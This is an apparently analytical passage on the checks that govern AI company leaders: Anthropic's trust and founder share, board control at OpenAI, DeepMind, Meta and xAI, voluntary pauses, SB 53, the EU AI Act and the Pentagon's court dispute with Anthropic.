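Anthropic's main check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees and rules meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number it elects was to grow with time and funding. The trust now elects four of seven directors.

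When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its seven founders a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the document companies file before such a sale. Any four founders can decide how to use the share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Outside shareholders therefore can't elect or remove anyone without the founders' support, unless the founders fail to reach a majority. In that case, the share is voted the way the public voted (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

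Anthropic's trust is more independent of the chief executive than OpenAI's foundation, because existing trustees choose new ones and Dario Amodei has no vote. But his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, chairs the company's board. The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), so they act mainly through the directors they choose.

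Those four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei. But according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, one of the four seats needs an additional approval. If that seat were empty, the trust's directors would have three of six votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and considers the trustees a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four current trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They may be good judges of character and institutions, but they would need help to decide whether a model is safe to train.

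The trust has not yet faced a crisis like OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, if the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, and the founders' share makes it easier for him to find allies.

### Control at the other companies

| Company | Who elects the directors | Could they dismiss the AI chief against his will? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation, whose board includes Altman | Yes, but the 2023 attempt lasted five days |
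| Anthropic | The trust elects four, and the founders in effect elect three | Yes, if the trust's four directors agree |
| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent, where two founders hold about half the votes | Yes, since Hassabis works for Alphabet |
| Meta | Shareholders, of whom Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes | Only briefly, since Zuckerberg could replace them |
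| xAI | Shareholders of SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and where Musk has most of the votes | Musk could block or reverse it |

Hassabis has the most ordinary position, with a boss who can overrule him. That protects against his errors but not those of the people above him, who also have to defend Google's market share. Zuckerberg and Musk have the fewest checks. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation, but it gave up that status in 2024.

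Some companies have deliberately weakened their boards in this way, and investors keep buying their shares. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Founders often argue that this structure protects long-term projects from impatient investors. It could also let a founder accept a costly delay for safety, but whether it makes the public safer depends almost entirely on the founder's judgment.

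### Limits that leaders set on themselves

All five companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The companies write these rules and can change them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise, TIME reported. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, provides for an update before any model reaches a "critical" level of danger, but OpenAI rated its Astra model critical for hacking ability before making the update. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI was improvising the safeguards. OpenAI slowed some training in August, restarted its largest training run on 28 August and has since released Astra.

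Leaders have also stopped work when no rule forced them to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that OpenAI paused model training because of the Hugging Face attack. According to Herbst, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

Amodei went further in November 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed legislation that would let the government block dangerous models and announced voluntary steps that Anthropic would take in the meantime. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial"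 in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

The delay probably postpones danger by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress:

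| Step | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | AI that fully automates AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research goes on. Waiting to use new models, by contrast, slows the research itself, and each delayed model then delays the next. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. The group also favours a much longer pause, so it has reason to emphasise how little this one achieves. Six weeks of security work could still be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.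 Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

A limit that the leader can lift is weak because it depends on the judgment it is supposed to correct. Suppose a chief executive promises to hold back any model with more than a 5% chance of causing a disaster. His next model has an 8% chance, but he has become too optimistic and estimates 4%. He releases it, believing that he has kept his promise.

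An outside body could also wrongly approve a dangerous model, but it is less likely that both it and the chief executive would approve the same one. If each would wrongly approve three dangerous models in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both would approve only about one in eleven. The benefit shrinks if the outside body relies on the company for all its information, because its mistakes will then resemble the chief executive's.

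Competition also makes a voluntary limit harder to keep. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more concerned about safety without slowing so much that customers leave. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, have asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if needed. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as a sign that the company would not slow down alone. A month later it slowed down alone for six weeks, which shows how much depends on a few people's decisions.

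Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It would be harder for one leader to lift an agreed limit than to break a private promise. But if the companies jointly decided whether safeguards were adequate, they would all gain from approving them. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, offered to work with OpenAI on the idea but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. As of early December, no such agreement existed.

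### Laws and outside reviewers

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal about eight minutes of its revenue.

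The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to stop further development when a model reaches critical capabilities and to work with outside testers. The new framework omits the first commitment and replaces the second with a statement that OpenAI "may" seek testers' input. It also applies mostly to released models, so it would have done little about the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

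New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither state requires companies to get its approval before releasing a model. Regulators will learn more than they did before, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

The European rules come closest to meeting all three conditions. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which cover systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, test a model, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. No AI chief appoints the Commission's officials. But the Commission has yet to show that it would order the withdrawal of a leading model that millions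 of Europeans use, and it cannot stop a company from training one in California. The Act applies to Meta and xAI even though Meta refused to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the access of an employee. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a first phase with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols for this phase cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Embedded evaluators could discover problems like the June warnings much sooner, but they can't stop a test, and the company that invited them could ask them to leave. Amodei wants a law to make such access compulsory.

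Employees can also inform outsiders if they are safe from reprisals. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against staff who assess catastrophic risks and report them, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The EU's general protection for whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Staff at some companies may need this encouragement to speak out. Herbst reports that Vishal Maini, a former Google DeepMind employee, told the advocacy group Palisade Research that when he joined, nobody at the company could speak publicly about possible human extinction. Whistleblowers still depend on a regulator, court or board that can act on their warnings.

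On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. It could help the signatories share information, but it gives nobody the authority to stop a company.

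### Courts, Congress and inspectors

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a test of the older checks on officials who direct the government's use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That designation is usually associated with foreign adversaries and can shut a company out of defence work.

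Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation; AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates the ruling to 27 August. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported.

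Federal judges hold office for life, which makes them about as independent of a defence secretary as anyone in government, and they can overturn an official's decision. But they mainly see the evidence the two sides bring, and they often defer to the government on national security. Neither ruling settled whether officials had judged the dangers of autonomous weapons correctly, and a court could uphold a reckless decision because it was legal. The case reached court only because Anthropic had the money and legal standing to sue. People under surveillance can't easily sue, since they may never learn they are being watched.

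Congress has more power than the courts to stop a policy before it does harm. It can forbid a use of AI, refuse to pay for it and compel officials to testify. But it depends on others for much of its information. Herbst relays a report that AI executives are racing to educate members of Congress because they believe no regulation can pass now and want to shape the rules that follow a first catastrophe. Those members would then learn about the danger from the people they might regulate. Members' independence from the president also varies with party loyalty, so the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may bring closer questioning when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

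Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, have the best access to information. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine documents and interview staff, including on secret programmes, but can only report and recommend. The president can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the legally required notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.
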